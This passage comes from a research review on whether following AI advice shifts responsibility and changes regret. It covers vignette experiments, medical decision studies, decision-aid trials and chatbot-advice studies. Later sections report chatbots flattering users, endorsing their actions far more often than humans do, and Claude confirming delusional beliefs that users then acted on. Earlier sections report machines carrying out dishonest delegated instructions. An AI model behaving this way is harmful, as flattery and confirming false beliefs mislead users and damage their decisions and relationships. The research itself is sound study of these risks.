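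Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by perceived autonomy, meaning how freely each teammate seems to act. Participants saw the AI as more constrained than a colleague, so the human seemed to be the one who could have decided otherwise. In a mediation analysis, perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect (5.33 of 12.15 points). This evidence is weaker than the main finding because the researchers did not vary autonomy. The AI's perceived capacity for thought and feeling did not explain the effect.

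The studies measure how people divide responsibility, not how much of it they feel. Someone who believes that software can't be responsible for anything has to assign all the responsibility to herself, even if she feels no guiltier than she would with a colleague. A person could in principle take 80% of the responsibility with an AI and 50% with a colleague, yet feel less responsible with the AI because the total is smaller.

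The evidence is mixed on whether involving a machine changes how responsible people feel. In research by Piotr Gaczek and Grzegorz Leszczyński, managers made ethically questionable marketing decisions on the recommendation of either an AI or a human team that used AI tools. Those who relied directly on the AI attracted more blame and also felt more responsible, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*. Feier and colleagues, however, describe an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which people divided money together with either a person or a computer. The kind of partner made no significant difference to how responsible or guilty they felt.

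### What researchers compare the AI with

Much of the disagreement between these studies disappears once we look at what each of them compared the AI with.

| | AI compared with | Measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feier and colleagues | Using one's own work | Payment after a bad outcome | Somewhat higher |
| Longin and colleagues | Inactive assistant | Driver's responsibility, rated by others | Lower |
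| Beretta and colleagues | Shop clerk | Felt responsibility | Probably lower |
| Beretta and colleagues | Shop clerk | Regret | No reliable difference |
| Stachowicz and Idzikowska | Human expert | Regret | No reliable difference |
| Kornowicz and colleagues | Senior analyst | Regret | Higher |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Human teammate | Responsibility, rated by oneself or others | Higher |

People held the human less responsible or treated them more leniently when a machine was involved than when the human had no help. Compared with help from another person, a machine's help usually made no difference or increased responsibility and regret. The exception is the smallest study, in which shoppers felt less responsible after following a website.

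Both patterns can be true, because a machine may give people less of an excuse than another person would, but more than they would have if they decided alone. Even with an AI teammate, Nyilasy and colleagues' participants took only about half to three fifths of the responsibility themselves, whereas someone who had approved the loans alone would have had nobody to share it with.

Suppose that felt responsibility (r in the earlier model) is 1 for people who decide alone, 0.75 for people who follow a chatbot and 0.6 for people who follow a human adviser, and that 40% of each group take the worse option. Mean regret is then 2.4 when deciding alone, 1.8 with the chatbot and 1.44 with the human. AI advice therefore increases regret by a quarter compared with human advice, but reduces it by a quarter compared with deciding alone. The numbers are invented, but they show that people can shift responsibility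 to an AI even if they feel more regret after its advice than after a human's.

The chatbot may leave the woman feeling more responsible for the job she took than if she had asked a career adviser, but less responsible than if she had decided alone. Which comparison matters depends on what she would otherwise have done.

### Blame, felt responsibility and regret

Regret doesn't necessarily fall when blame does. If the engineering job goes badly, the woman's husband may blame her more for trusting a chatbot than he would if she had trusted a career adviser. She may think she did the sensible thing and feel only half responsible, but still regret the choice intensely because she knows exactly what the insurer would have paid her.

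One of the studies by Nyilasy and colleagues compares self-judgments with judgments of others. Participants rated either themselves or an employee called Jo.

| | AI teammate | Human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 55.64 | 45.30 |
| Responsibility assigned to Jo | 64.10 | 55.08 |

Participants rated themselves about 9 points less responsible than they rated Jo. An AI teammate raised both ratings by a similar amount, so in this case the change in how others judge someone would have been a fair guide to the change in how responsible she feels, though not to how responsible she feels overall. But all of these participants were imagining the situation, and someone who really faces an audit has stronger reasons to excuse herself.

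Whether feeling less responsible also reduces regret is less certain. In the gambling game by Wagner and colleagues, responsibility almost vanished when a computer chose, but about a third of regret remained. Beretta and colleagues found a moderate fall in responsibility and no detectable fall in regret, which may be a smaller case of the same pattern. None of the experiments in the first table of the previous subsection measured blame, felt responsibility and regret in the same decision, so they can't show how much a change in one affects the others.

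The "delegation regret" that Pochampally and colleagues describe is another kind of regret, because it can arise without a bad outcome. Students trusted the AI agent least with the email to a professor, which they could not take back. Their trust did not fall as much when the agent checked a final assignment before submission, although the stakes were higher, perhaps because they could verify the result. The researchers identified delegation regret in students' written comments, and none of the seven ratings measured it, so it can't be compared with the regret scores in the other studies. It is still a reason to ask people who use AI agents exactly what they regret.

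### Responsibility before the choice

Beretta and colleagues worry that people who feel less responsible when following a computer may take more risks. If so, a machine could both make decisions worse and reduce regret over them, like the harmful adviser in the model.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) provide some related evidence in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. People instructed machines to carry out tasks in which cheating paid. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour* reports that people sought more cheating when they could get it without telling the machine exactly what to do, for example by giving it a general goal. This was true whether they had chosen to delegate or had to, so the effect isn't just due to dishonest people being keener to delegate. A Max Planck Institute for Human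 Development summary adds that machines were often more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

One explanation is that people feel less responsible for cheating they never spelled out. But requests for cheating don't measure felt responsibility, and people might also use vague goals because doing so is less embarrassing. By contrast, relying on an AI made the managers studied by Gaczek and Leszczyński feel more responsible and less willing to make ethically questionable decisions. They were considering a specific recommendation that they would have to approve, while someone who sets a general goal can avoid looking closely at how the machine reaches it.

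This difference could matter for people who ask chatbots for personal advice. If the woman asks which job would suit her better and reads the reasons, she has to think about the choice at least a little, whereas if she tells an agent to "sort out the job offers", she can avoid thinking about what she is giving up. Delegating the choice might reduce her regret, but it might also make her less likely to end up in the right job.

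### The missing comparison

Unlike the studies of regret after AI advice described above, the experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) included people who decided alone. Its final sample was 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 first, some discussed it with another person, and the rest had no advice. The researchers truthfully told those who got advice whether their adviser was a human or an AI, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind changed how much they chose to give.

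This would be a good starting point for a study of regret, because an adviser that leaves decisions unchanged resembles the useless adviser in the model. If its users later reported less regret than people who decided alone, responsibility shifting would be a much more likely reason than better decisions. Researchers would still have to check individual choices, because advice could leave the average donation unchanged while persuading some people to give more and others to give less.

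A donation is not ideal for this purpose, since most participants win nothing and nobody finds out how a different split would have turned out. Researchers could replace it with a choice between two investments and show everyone the results of both. People in the advice groups stated a preference before the conversation, while people without advice went straight to their final decision. Committing to a preference can itself affect how responsible someone feels, so researchers would also need to have everyone state one.

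## Medical decisions made by doctors instead of patients

Doctors know much more about treatments than their patients do, and patients may live with the results for years. If leaving a choice to an expert protects people from regret, the effect should be easier to see in medicine than in the experiments above, where most losses were small or imaginary.

### Parents of dying newborns

In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) analyzed interviews with nine American and ten French parents whose babies had died after a decision to limit life support. The American parents had made this decision themselves, while in France the doctors had made it and assumed the parents' consent. Orfali had collected the interviews for a larger study of newborn intensive care units, and the researchers contacted these parents two or three months after the death.

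The American parents often spoke of guilt. Sharon (all names are fictitious) said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." Bridget kept thinking that her son would still be alive if the ventilator had stayed on. None of the French parents mentioned guilt, and most expressed less grief. Nora said she had no regrets about the decision "because I didn't decide, as a mother, to stop my son's life." She also thought she was in no position to object to a specialist's judgment, so she may have felt better partly because she trusted the doctor, not only because she hadn't made the choice.

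Parents in both countries had mixed feelings about who should decide. Bridget was angry that doctors had operated on her son without asking her, but also wondered how they had got her to agree to remove the ventilator. Corinne, in France, was upset that nobody had involved her, but approved of doctors sparing mothers the choice.

A comparison of two countries can't show that making the decision caused the Americans' guilt. French doctors told parents less about the alternatives. American parents dealt with medical teams that changed more often, and they may have had less faith in doctors to begin with. Botti and colleagues acknowledge these differences and also point out that American parents had less power than it seems, because doctors often offered to withdraw treatment only when the baby was likely to die anyway.

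The French and American families also differed in their circumstances. All ten French parents were married or lived with the other parent, while at least two of the nine Americans were single. Three of the French parents had a surviving twin to care for, compared with one American. In such a small group, a few families can change the overall impression. Bridget, who expressed some of the strongest guilt, was single and on public assistance.

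### Experiments on the same decision

Botti and colleagues ran three vignette experiments with students at Cornell University to separate these differences from the effect of choosing. In the first, 177 students imagined being the parent of Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator after a brain hemorrhage. Julie would die without treatment. Treatment gave her a 60% chance of surviving, but with impairments so severe that she could never walk or speak.

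Some students made the decision themselves, and 71% of them chose to withdraw treatment. Others read that the doctors had explained both options and then decided to withdraw it. A third group read that the doctors had decided to withdraw treatment without mentioning that it could continue. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. It leaves out the students who chose to continue treatment, so that everyone compared had imagined the same death.

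| | Parent decided | Doctors decided after explaining both options | Doctors decided without mentioning the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 7.35 | 6.61 | 7.53 |
| Confidence that the decision was best | 6.77 | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| Liked having (or not having) to decide | 1.60 | 6.54 | 5.77 |
| Would rather have had the other role | 2.74 | 4.76 | 4.48 |

Students felt somewhat better when the doctors explained both options and then decided, even though they were less confident that the decision was right. Their negative feelings were about 12% weaker than those of students who had decided themselves, measured from the bottom of the scale. Regret fell much further in the gambling game when a computer chose, but the two results aren't comparable because Botti and colleagues didn't ask about regret. They averaged six feelings, including guilt, distress and unhappiness. A parent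 would be distressed by Julie's death whoever had decided, so guilt may have fallen by much more than the average did.

The students in the third column had no say either, but they felt as bad as those who had decided. Botti and colleagues had considered that choosing might hurt because it forces people to compare the options. This result counts against that explanation, because students who never heard of the alternative should then have felt better. Responsibility can't explain why they felt worse than the other nonchoosers either, since neither group was responsible. They may have resented not being told. The woman with two job offers might likewise feel little relief if an AI agent accepted one without telling her about the other.

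In the second experiment, the doctors explained both options and decided to continue treatment. Negative feelings averaged 6.25 among the 35 students who read this and 6.97 among the 111 who made their own decision. Twenty of the 35 said they would have withdrawn treatment. Their confidence that the doctors' decision was best averaged only 3.70, but being overruled made no reliable difference to how bad they felt.

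The students whose doctors decided may have felt better partly because they imagined a different outcome. All of them imagined that treatment continued, whereas 77 of the 111 students who decided for themselves chose to withdraw it and so imagined that Julie died. The results are therefore not a clear case of people feeling better about a decision they considered worse.

### When the doctor only recommends

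The third experiment most closely resembles taking advice from a chatbot. In half of the vignettes, the doctors gave their opinion that "there is nothing else to be done but withdrawing the treatment". Some parents still made the final decision, while for others the doctors decided. The table shows average negative feelings among students who imagined that treatment was withdrawn.

| | Parent decided | Doctors decided |
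|---|---|---|
| Doctors did not say that withdrawal was the only option | 7.42 | 6.40 |
| Doctors said that withdrawal was the only option | 6.81 | 6.89 |

Once the doctors had given this opinion, it no longer mattered who made the decision. Botti and colleagues conclude that a firm recommendation can spare people much of the distress of choosing while still letting them choose. The opinion had no reliable effect on what students chose, and 74% of them withdrew treatment overall. If the opinion did make them feel better, the doctors were like the useless adviser in the earlier model, who improves people's feelings without improving their decisions.

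The experiment gives good evidence that the doctors' opinion narrowed the gap between the two groups, but only weak evidence, weaker than the table suggests, that it made choosing easier to bear. The gap of about one point disappeared partly because students who made the decision felt 0.61 points better, but also because those whose doctors decided felt 0.49 points worse. A rough calculation from the reported figures suggests that either change could easily be due to chance.

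Students also disliked having to choose but did not want to give up the choice. In the third experiment, those who decided rated how much they liked having to decide at 1.48 on average, and how much they would rather have left it to the doctors at only 3.75. Those whose doctors decided rated how much they would rather have decided themselves at 6.78 on average. Anyone who counts the relief of not deciding as a benefit has to weigh it against this wish, a moral question covered in a later section.

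Nobody in these experiments gave up the choice voluntarily, so the results may apply more to French hospitals than to people who ask a chatbot for help.

### Regret scores among real patients

Surveys that measure patients' regret usually use the Decision Regret Scale, which is normally scored from 0 to 100. *A systematic review of the factors associated with regret post-cancer treatment* (Szproch and Maguire, 2020) covers 72 studies with nearly 28,000 participants. Ten of the studies reported average scores on this scale, ranging from 4.9 to 22.1, with an overall mean of 14.4. At least two of the 72 studies scored the scale from 5 to 25, so if these are among the ten, the usual average is slightly higher.

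Regret scores vary with the condition and the decision. *Decision regret after external beam radiotherapy and high dose-rate brachytherapy boost* (2025) found an average of 11 among patients with prostate cancer, 12% of whom scored above 25, the usual threshold for high regret. *Decision regret in patients with head-and-neck cancer undergoing radiotherapy* (2025) found an average of 23.6, with 39% above 25. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* (Naye, Tousignant-Laflamme and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 28.8 among 1,373 Canadians, half of whom scored above 25. The researchers asked each person about the most difficult decision in their care, which probably explains some of the difference.

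Wang, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Regret about surgical decisions among early‐stage breast cancer patients*, tested whether regret depends on who decided. They surveyed 154 women in Taiwan who had had surgery to remove either a breast or only the tumor. Women survive equally well after either surgery if radiation follows removal of the tumor, so the better option depends largely on what the patient cares about. The women reported who had made the decision and who they would have preferred to make it. The table gives their average regret, converted to the usual scale of 0 to 100.

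| | Number of women | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Decided herself | 18 | 17 |
| Decided together with the surgeon | 97 | 15 |
| Left it to the surgeon | 39 | 17 |
| Had the role she wanted | 106 | 13 |
| Was more involved than she wanted | 21 | 21 |
| Was less involved than she wanted | 27 | 21 |

Women who left the decision to the surgeon regretted it as much as women who decided alone. But the groups were small, and judging by the spread of scores, the true difference could be about 11 points in either direction. Women who did not have the role they wanted in the decision reported about 8 points more regret, whether they had been involved too much or too little. This link was clear only among women with stage II cancer, the most advanced stage in the study.

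Other research suggests that a patient's preferred role matters. Szproch and Maguire list seven studies, including this one, that linked regret to whether patients were as involved as they wanted to be. Fielding's *Surgical treatment decision making in breast cancer among Chinese women* found that most women in Hong Kong who had to decide without their surgeon's input felt too involved. Women who felt too involved were less confident in their choice.

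A few studies link patients' involvement in decisions to less regret. Cancer patients who reported more shared decision-making were less likely to have moderate or high regret about the device used to deliver drugs into their veins, according to *Latent Profiles of Decision Regret and Associated Factors* (2026). Hou, Chen and colleagues report in *Decision regret related to urinary diversion choices after cystectomy* that regret seems much more common among Chinese bladder cancer patients than in similar studies from other regions. They suggest that this may be because doctors or relatives often decide in mainland China. The pattern in France is the opposite. Both patterns come from comparing countries, so neither is good evidence that who made the decision caused the difference in regret.

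Together, the surveys provide no evidence that patients who leave decisions to their doctors generally regret them less. If anything, regret is lowest among patients who shared the decision or had the role they wanted.

### Why these correlations can mislead

Leaving a decision to the doctor could still reduce regret if the patients who do so would have had more regret anyway. The sickest patients may be the least able to weigh treatments, and Szproch and Maguire found that patients in poorer health tend to have more regret.

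For example, suppose that leaving the decision to the doctor lowers every patient's regret score by 5 points. Mildly ill patients score 10 if they decide themselves and 5 if the doctor does, while severely ill patients score 30 and 25. There are 100 patients in each group, and 20 of the mildly ill and 40 of the severely ill leave the decision to the doctor. These 60 patients average 18.3, and the other 140 average 18.6. A researcher who ignored the severity of the patients' illness would conclude that leaving the decision to the doctor hardly affects regret.

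Wang and colleagues partly dealt with this problem. They surveyed only women with early-stage cancer and accounted for the stage, the type of surgery and how much the after-effects of treatment bothered each woman. Who had decided still made no reliable difference. But they left out 49 women who said they had been offered only removal of the breast. Excluding them made sense in a study of choices, but their surgeons may have had the most control over the decision.

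Patients who share in decisions may also have less regret because of the kind of doctor they have. A doctor who involves patients may also listen better and explain side effects more fully. Szproch and Maguire report less regret among patients who felt their doctor was empathetic, and more among those with incomplete information. If these doctors' patients would have been satisfied even when the doctor decided for them, sharing the decision did little to reduce regret.

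Regret might also change how patients remember the decision. Half of the women in Taiwan had surgery at least 18 months before the survey. A woman who is unhappy with the result may come to think that the surgeon pushed her into it, or that she should have had more say. She would then count as someone who left the choice to the surgeon or did not get the role she wanted, even if she was content with her role at the time. Researchers could check this by asking patients about their preferred role before the consultation and their actual role right after it.

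An unwanted role may still cause regret. A patient who wanted to decide may keep thinking about the option she would have picked, and one who wanted the surgeon to decide may blame herself for a choice she felt unable to make. If so, giving every patient the same role would raise regret for some and lower it for others, and the average might not change. People who choose to consult a chatbot have picked their own role, so they may regret the outcome less than people whose employer or hospital makes them use one.

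### Trials of decision aids

Trials of patient decision aids avoid many of these problems because researchers assign the aids at random. Decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options, describe their benefits and harms, and help patients work out what matters most to them. A careful chatbot could do roughly the same without recommending anything.

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, last reviewed these trials in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024). The review covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants. The table compares patients who got a decision aid with patients who got usual care, which could include general information.

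| | Effect of decision aids | 95% confidence interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (0 to 100) | 11.9 points higher | 10.6 to 13.2 higher | 107 |
| Informed choice that fits the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely | 1.44 to 2.13 times | 21 |
| Patient passive in the decision | 0.72 times as likely | 0.59 to 0.88 times | 21 |
| Regret (0 to 100) | 1.2 points lower | 3.1 lower to 0.6 higher | 22 |

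Patients with a decision aid knew more and were much more likely to make an informed choice that suited them, but their regret hardly changed. In Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, Stacey and colleagues conclude that regret did not differ, and they rate the certainty of this evidence as high. They list regret among the possible adverse effects and present the result as reassurance that decision aids do no harm. The result also suggests that regret scores may not detect better decisions.

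Decision aids may still reduce regret slightly. The average regret score is typically about 15, so a fall of 3 points would remove a fifth of it. Suppose that 40% of patients make an informed choice that fits their values with usual care, and 70% do with a decision aid. If these patients have an average regret score of 10 and the others 20, the decision aid lowers mean regret from 16 to 13, which is about the largest fall consistent with the trials. If the others average only 15, the fall is 1.5 points, close to the actual estimate. Decision aids may therefore improve decisions a lot but reduce regret too little to detect, even in 22 trials with 3,707 participants.

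Naye and colleagues write that an updated Cochrane review found less regret with decision aids in trials with a low risk of bias. If so, including weaker trials may obscure a benefit in the overall average. Szproch and Maguire also list six cancer studies that linked decision aids to regret and three that did not. But counting studies ignores their size and the size of the effects, so the pooled result is better evidence.

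Decision aids may also make patients feel more responsible, since patients who use them are less often passive. In the earlier model, suppose that patients with usual care take the worse option 40% of the time and their r is 3/4. With a decision aid, they take it 30% of the time, but r rises to 1. Mean regret is 1.8 in both cases, even though patients with the aid make a quarter fewer mistakes. Their greater feeling of responsibility hides the improvement, just as feeling less responsible hid the worse decisions people made with the harmful adviser.

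This probably doesn't explain the whole result. If 25% of patients are passive with usual care, a decision aid reduces that to 18%, so only 7 in 100 take a more active role. To cancel out a large reduction in mistakes, patients who were already involved would also have to feel considerably more responsible. Stacey and colleagues don't report how responsible patients felt.

Some trials that find no change in regret are weak evidence about the effect of better information. In *Efficacy of a Decision Aid in Breast Cancer Patients Considering Immediate Reconstruction*, women given the decision aid felt better prepared than those given a leaflet, but they did not know more about breast reconstruction. Their regret was also no lower, and at the last follow-up 34% of all participants had regret scores of 30 or more. Since the aid hadn't improved their knowledge, there was little reason to expect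 it to reduce their regret.

No comparable set of trials randomly assigned patients to have a doctor decide for them. Decision aids generally help patients take part in a decision, whereas many chatbot users want a recommendation. A chatbot that only laid out the woman's two jobs and asked what mattered to her could improve her choice considerably but barely change her regret score. Her score might fall more if the chatbot told her firmly that only one job made sense, even if she would have taken that job anyway.

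## What happened to people who acted on chatbot advice

In a randomized trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, about three quarters of people who got personal advice from a chatbot said they had acted on it (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Participants discussed their own problems and lived with the results of what they did, so their situation was closer to that of the woman with two job offers than to that of people who imagine a missed meeting or bet on a wheel of fortune.

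### A trial of personal advice

In July 2025, the researchers recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Participants filled in questionnaires on their mood and well-being, picked health, careers or relationships as their topic, and answered 16 questions about it. One career question was whether they thought they had chosen the wrong path. They then spent 20 minutes talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model popular at the time.

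The researchers randomly gave each participant one of nine versions of the chatbot. Eight offered personal advice and differed in how much their instructions stressed safety, whether they called for specific steps, and whether they included information about the participant. The ninth, a control, discussed a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants returned for a second session two to three weeks later.

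Of the people who had discussed a personal problem with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. Giving the chatbot information about the participant raised this rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. In the control group, where the chatbot had given people tips about their hobbies, 59.5% said they had followed the advice. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as other advice. An AI model rated the stakes by how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming the advice was. In a separate breakdown by topic, people followed advice on careers less often than advice on health (64.8% against 73.0%).

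These figures are self-reported, and "following advice" could mean anything from going to bed earlier to leaving a partner. They are a poor guide to how many people would take a job because a chatbot recommended it.

People were also more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. Surprising advice often differs from what a person was inclined to do, and Woolley and Sah found that people feel more culpable when they follow bad advice against their own inclination. The advice that people follow most readily could therefore cause the most self-blame when it turns out badly. But the chatbot researchers did not ask participants what they had been leaning toward, and advice can be surprising without replacing an earlier plan.

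### How participants rated the advice

Right after the conversation, participants rated how concrete, safe and surprising the advice was, how valuable it was to them and to other people, and how confident they were in it. They also said whether they intended to follow it and how likely they were to recommend the chatbot. At the second session, they reported whether they had followed the advice and answered one more question on a five-point scale: "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?"

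None of the paper's outcome measures covered regret or felt responsibility. One question before the conversation used the word "regret," but it was about having hurt other people.

The question about feeling better doesn't measure regret. The woman might answer yes because the engineering job suits her, or because the chatbot ended weeks of indecision. Someone who followed good advice about a divorce might answer no and still be sure it was the right choice.

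The answers also varied little with the kind of advice. The table compares people who followed the advice with those who did not. Well-being is a single score that combines 90 questionnaire items, in units of roughly one standard deviation.

| | Personal advice | Hobby conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Extra "feel better" rating among those who followed it | 1.00 | 0.98 |
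| Extra gain in well-being among those who followed it | 0.11 | 0.17 |

People who followed the chatbot's advice gained more than those who ignored it, and the difference was as large for tips about a hobby as for advice about a personal problem. This suggests that the followers were different to begin with. They may have been more motivated to change something in their lives, or more inclined to give the researchers cheerful answers. If the trial had included a question about regret, followers might have reported less of it for the same reasons.

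### What the result on well-being can show

The comparison between the randomly assigned advice and control groups is more reliable. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower on well-being than people who had discussed a hobby, perhaps because hobbies are more pleasant to discuss. Two to three weeks later, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. About 6 to 8% of participants developed signs of depression or anxiety above the usual clinical threshold, with similar rates in all groups.

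So the advice probably did not make people much happier or unhappier on average than a chat about hobbies, but it could still have changed some decisions a great deal. If it saved 1 person in 20 from a serious mistake, and each of them was 0.6 standard deviations better off, average well-being would rise by 0.03 standard deviations. If it led 1 person in 20 into an equally serious mistake, the average would fall by the same amount. Both changes are within the interval. If it did both, the average would not change.

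Three weeks is also too short for many decisions to take effect. Someone who followed advice to look for a new job would probably still have been in the old one at the second session. Well-being depends on health, money, family and the weather too, so even an excellent decision may hardly affect the score.

People in the control group had also talked to a friendly chatbot, and most had followed its tips. We therefore can't tell from the trial how people would have fared with no chatbot, or how they would have handled the same problem alone. Adding the Decision Regret Scale to the second session would not have solved this, because the control group would have rated decisions about hobbies. A better comparison group would think or write about a personal problem for 20 minutes without advice.

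The results may not apply to the chatbots people use now. The trial used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which newer models have since superseded. A second model also checked every message and replaced any that looked harmful. Without this filter, 22 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful message.

### Regret about sharing information

In a more recent experiment, *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did ask participants about regret, but not about regret over following advice. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire about the participant, and a third had no information about them.

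The researchers list "decision regret" among their research questions. After the last session, participants rated whether sharing information about themselves had been the right decision, whether they regretted it and whether they would do it again. These statements closely match three of the five on the Decision Regret Scale, but the decision they refer to is telling the chatbot about one's life. Ratings for the two personalized versions of the chatbot did not differ reliably from those for the third. A person could be glad to have confided in the chatbot and still regret following its advice, or the reverse.

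Participants had little time to regret the advice, because the final survey came right after the last session. One of the five topics was planning a difficult conversation, and most of those conversations probably hadn't happened by then.

Even so, they found the chatbot more useful as the days went by, and their agreement with "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today" rose by about 0.08 points per session on a seven-point scale. Ratings also rose for the version that knew nothing about them, so better knowledge of the user can't fully explain the increase. The changing daily topics may have contributed, since a chatbot may be more useful for planning a conversation than for listing the qualities of a good relationship.

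By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert such as a therapist. They felt this way before they could learn much about the results of following the advice.

### Flattering advice

People can prefer advice that makes them less willing to put things right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people on the effects of flattering advice. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how such advice affected people's judgments of their own behavior and of the chatbot.

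In one experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it with a chatbot that was set up either to endorse their actions or not to. Afterwards, people whose chatbot had endorsed their actions rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

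Users preferred the flattering chatbot even though its effect on their relationships was worse. It is less clear that its advice was worse, because no one checked who had been at fault in these conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. An experiment with written scenarios, in which Reddit readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, gives better evidence on this point. The 804 participants imagined being that person and read either a flattering answer or one that agreed with the Reddit verdict. Those who read the flattering answer rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right and 1.45 points less willing to make amends than those who read the other answer.

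Neither experiment included people who got no advice, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. Cheng and colleagues also measured only what people intended to do.

Participants did not report regret, but flattery would probably reduce it. If the woman quarrels with her husband over the new job and the chatbot assures her that she did nothing wrong, she may never apologize. She is unlikely to regret not apologizing, because she has adopted the chatbot's view of the quarrel. In the UK trial, an exploratory analysis also linked flattery to higher rates of following advice, although a broader measure of sycophancy showed no reliable link. A flattering chatbot might therefore get more approval and compliance, and leave people with less regret, without giving better advice.

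### Signs of harm in real conversations

These experiments ended before most people could see how their decisions turned out, but records of ordinary chatbot use sometimes include the outcome. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from about a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

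They looked for cases in which a conversation could lead someone to believe something false, make value judgments that were not really her own, or act in ways that did not fit her values. For example, the chatbot could confirm the woman's unfounded suspicion that the insurer is about to collapse. It could tell her that caring about salary is shallow, and she could accept this without asking herself whether she agrees. Or it could write a message telling her husband what she has decided, and she could send it unchanged.

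A small AI model first removed less relevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of the three risks as none, mild, moderate or severe. A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so these ratings mostly describe harm that could happen. When the larger model rated a risk moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as the person expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

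On a test set, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard because there are only four levels. A model could meet it while often confusing mild with moderate, and would then count the wrong conversations.

Severe risks were rare. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The news site BOOM, in *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, gives a rate of 1 in 6,000 for severe risks involving actions. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

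Signs of actual harm were rarer still. The model found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 of the 1.5 million), for actions in 0.018% (about 270), and for value judgments in none. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, a post about the research, states that AI's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases. That may be true, but the study doesn't show it, because a conversation with no sign of harm may still not have helped.

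### Continued belief and regret

In two groups of about 50 conversations each, people reacted differently after acting on what a chatbot told them. Users in one group had come to believe, for example, that the police were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them, and Claude had supported these beliefs. Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements, and some lost money or got into legal trouble. Most of these users still expressed their beliefs rather than regret.

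Users in the other group had sent messages that Claude had written or helped write, usually to a romantic interest, a former partner or a relative. Many regretted it immediately. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", often after the recipient had rejected or blocked them.

Regret is an unreliable way to judge advice when people still hold the belief that led them to act. A man who cuts off his brother because he thinks the brother is spying on him will not regret it as long as he believes this, since he thinks the alternative was to stay in contact with a spy. He could truthfully score 0 on the Decision Regret Scale because the chatbot supported his belief.

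The people who sent messages quickly learned how the other person reacted, and could easily imagine having written something else. Their remark about intuition fits Woolley and Sah's finding. Some also blamed the chatbot, with comments such as "you made me do stupid things", but regretted the message anyway. Blaming an adviser evidently doesn't always remove regret, though it may have reduced it here, since people who write their own disastrous messages might feel even worse.

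Users who said "It wasn't me" probably meant that the message did not sound like them, rather than that they weren't responsible for it. Many of them had repeatedly asked Claude what to say and sent its wording unchanged. A few users in similar conversations asked it to "think instead of me". They sent the messages themselves but had handed over most of the decision.

We can't use the two groups to determine which kind of advice people regret more often. The model treated regret as a sign of a harmful action, so it was bound to find regret among the users it picked out. Someone who sent a message Claude wrote and was happy with it would not have been counted. Users who acted on a false belief were counted whether or not they regretted it. The comparison does show that people can act on bad advice, suffer for it and feel no regret.

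### Approval before and after harm

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues analyzed over 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The table compares the share of thumbs-up with the average for all rated conversations.

| | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that the harm had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
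| Value judgments that were not the user's own | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions that did not fit the user's values | Above average | Well below average |

Users tended to approve of conversations that put them at risk. Approval was much lower when there were signs of harm to their actions or value judgments. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, as one would expect of people who think the chatbot has shown them the truth.

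Approval stayed high among users who had acted on false beliefs. *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a summary on an online forum, is therefore too general when it says that users tend to rate disempowering conversations poorly when they seem to have acted on them.

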